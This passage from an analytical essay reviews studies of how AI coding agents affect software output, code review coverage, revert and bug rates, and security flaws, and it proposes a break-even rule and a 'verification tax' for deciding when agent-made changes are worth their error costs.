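output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

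where c is the amount of code coming in and h is human effort, both relative to their levels before AI. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result resembles the limit in Amdahl's law, where the slow part of the work caps the speed of the whole.

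Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may take time to find them.

#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

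The average number of pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company's target measure, merged pull requests (those accepted into the code) per engineer, including engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31. He and colleagues also compared developers with one another in the same months, to remove changes that affected everyone, and found that AI was associated with an increase by a factor of 1.46. Their estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

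Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, which came mostly in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was too small to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects, and it matters to a firm whose production database is accessed through old code.

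Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, also rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request at the final rate. The invented firm saves $15 of an engineer's time on an ordinary edit and pays almost nothing to run its agent. A pull request may contain several such edits, but at prices like these the firm would have to subtract the agent's cost from its savings.

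The amount of code produced is a poor measure of benefit unless the quality of the code stays the same. In a METR note giving his own opinion, Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled the researchers' effective output, but this assumes that each line of code is as good as before and no more verbose.

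### Reviews, reverts and security flaws

Reviewers catch some of the extra errors before they do any harm. After firms adopted agents, the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and the time from submission to merging rose by 49%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which relays an Ars Technica report on Chen and Stratton's study. Agents may make more mistakes than people, or reviewers may be stricter with code they didn't see a colleague write. Finding and fixing these errors takes time, which is one reason finished work rose so little.

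Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when they have more to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that at 224 organisations working on AI, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect differences between contributors more than differences in how reviewers treat AI code.

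Although review was thinner, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly at He's company. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The fall in reverts as a share of all pull requests is weak evidence that quality held steady. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4 times, and the share fell only because pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, but without records from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones introduced by AI. A developer's revert rate counts the changes they undo, which may be someone else's, so it doesn't directly measure how often their own changes fail.

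An earlier study by He and some of the same colleagues was less reassuring. They made a similar comparison using open-source projects that adopted Cursor, and found that development sped up only briefly while the code became more complex over the long term. Complex code is harder to change safely, so some of the harm comes later. However, He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others, in which developers who later worked on code written with AI had no more trouble maintaining it than code written without AI.

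Bhati cites Stanford's SWE-chat, a set of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which agent-written code had more security vulnerabilities than human-written code. The agents and humans may have been writing code for different purposes, which could explain some of the difference. In Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which Bhati also cites, organisations that used more AI delivered software faster, but their releases caused problems more often. The survey compares organisations at different levels of adoption, so it can't show that AI caused the additional problems.

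### Why average defect rates miss the costly failures

The revert rate can stay flat while the expected cost of errors rises sharply. Suppose the invented firm's agent began to get 10% of database changes wrong instead of 5%. The firm would lose another $50,000 a month on average, but its overall error rate would rise only from 0.51% to 0.52%. Even if every error were reverted, detecting that increase would take about 8 million actions before the change and 8 million after it. The full data set in the He study has fewer than 200,000 pull requests.

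Counting only severe failures would avoid this dilution but leave very few to count. If one pull request in 100,000 caused a severe failure, He's data would contain about two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate, researchers would need about 2.4 million pull requests with AI and as many without.

Revert counts also include only errors that someone notices and can undo. He and colleagues looked for bug fixes within 14 days, but the developer with the needlessly expensive cloud database noticed the problem only after six months. Reverting the code that wiped a table doesn't restore the records either, so a revert after a harmless error counts the same as one after the loss of a database.

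AI may also change which errors remain. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot at writing code for statistical analysis in economics. The agent eliminated almost all loud failures, where the code doesn't run or doesn't return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, where the code runs and returns a wrong value. If a chatbot's 100 failures were half loud and half silent, the agent would leave about 25, nearly all silent, and checking whether the code runs would find almost none of them. The study did not look at software teams, but wiping the shared test database is also a silent failure.

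Finally, the records that researchers use don't include the harm a failure does to people who rely on the software. Code repositories show who changed what, and app marketplaces show downloads and ratings, but neither would record that a customer lost a week's bookings. Demirer and colleagues can infer quality only from signs of use, such as downloads and ratings, and their marketplaces leave out most software that businesses buy or build for themselves. Reports of outages and deleted databases can describe the harm but, like user complaints, can't be used to calculate how often it happens.

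### The verification tax

Checking is a cost that many measures of speed leave out. Bhati proposes a ratio for it, the verification tax:

verification tax = (testing + review + security checks + rework) / generation

Each term is a cost in money. Testing covers the automated tests that run on each change, rework covers correcting the problems that those tests or a reviewer find, and generation covers running the model and its tools. If an agent writes a change for $5, and testing costs $1, review $22.50 and rework $6.50 on average, the verification tax is $30 divided by $5, or 6.

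Bhati uses the ratio to explain how the same tool could produce the conflicting results in studies of productivity. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand, and a developer using AI has a draft after 20. In a new project with good tests, checking and correcting the draft might take 30 minutes, so the task takes half as long. In an old project with strict standards, checking and correcting might take 99 minutes, so the task takes 19% longer, as in METR's first trial.

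The stage at which researchers measure output also matters, because a count of commits includes work that nobody has reviewed yet, while a count of releases comes after most of the checking. This is consistent with the increase being 180% for commits but 30% for releases. Bhati also cites three randomised company trials in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, which may be because checking took little time there.

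Nobody has yet measured the time spent checking across these studies, and other factors could also explain why their results differ. The tools improved between studies. He et al. also found that output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled after about nine months, so a short study would miss most of the gain. To test Bhati's account, researchers would need to time the checking separately in old and new projects while everyone used the same tools.

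The ratio is also hard to use as a target. If the price of running the model halved, the tax in the example would double from 6 to 12, even though checking would cost the same and the firm would be better off. Skipping the review would cut the tax from 6 to 1.5 but make the firm worse off if the review was catching expensive errors. Bhati therefore warns against minimising the tax and recommends lowering the cost of checking while holding reliability fixed.

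The formula also omits the cost of errors that get through review. Bhati includes incidents in a separate list of software delivery costs, but not in the tax. This may not matter much for ordinary edits, but when the firm changes its database, a bad change costs $50,000 and the review costs $22.50, so the formula leaves out most of the expected cost.

### Putting the studies into the break-even rule

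Of the terms in the break-even rule, the studies provide the most evidence on the saving S and almost none on the severity L.

| Term | What the studies provide | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Saving (S) | Estimates for mixed coding work, from 19% more time per task to 180% more commits | The saving on rare tasks, after review and the cost of running the model |
| Human error rate | Revert rates before developers adopted AI | Human error rates on database changes |
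| Model's error rate | Revert shares after adoption, and requests for changes | The model's error rate on each kind of action |
| Severity (L) | Nothing in money | The cost of severe failures, including to customers |

For database changes, the wide disagreement about speed hardly affects the decision, because the agent's 5% error rate is far above the break-even rate whether AI slows engineers down or speeds them up. An engineer's hour costs $90. If AI made the work take 19% longer, as in METR's first trial, the firm would lose $17 per change and the break-even error rate would be 0.97%, just below the engineers' own 1%. If AI made the engineer 2.8 times as fast, the most generous reading of the GitHub figures, the firm would save $58 per change and the break-even rate would be 1.12%.

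Speed matters much more for ordinary edits, where an error costs $100 and the engineer's time costs $15. The same two estimates would put the break-even error rate from 2.9 percentage points below the engineers' own rate to 9.6 points above it. Ordinary edits also make up most of the work in the field studies, so the evidence on speed is most useful where errors cost little.

A company could supply the missing terms from its own records. For each production failure, it would need to log the kind of action that caused it, whether a person or an agent took that action, and what the failure cost the company and its customers. It would also need to count the actions of each kind that went well.
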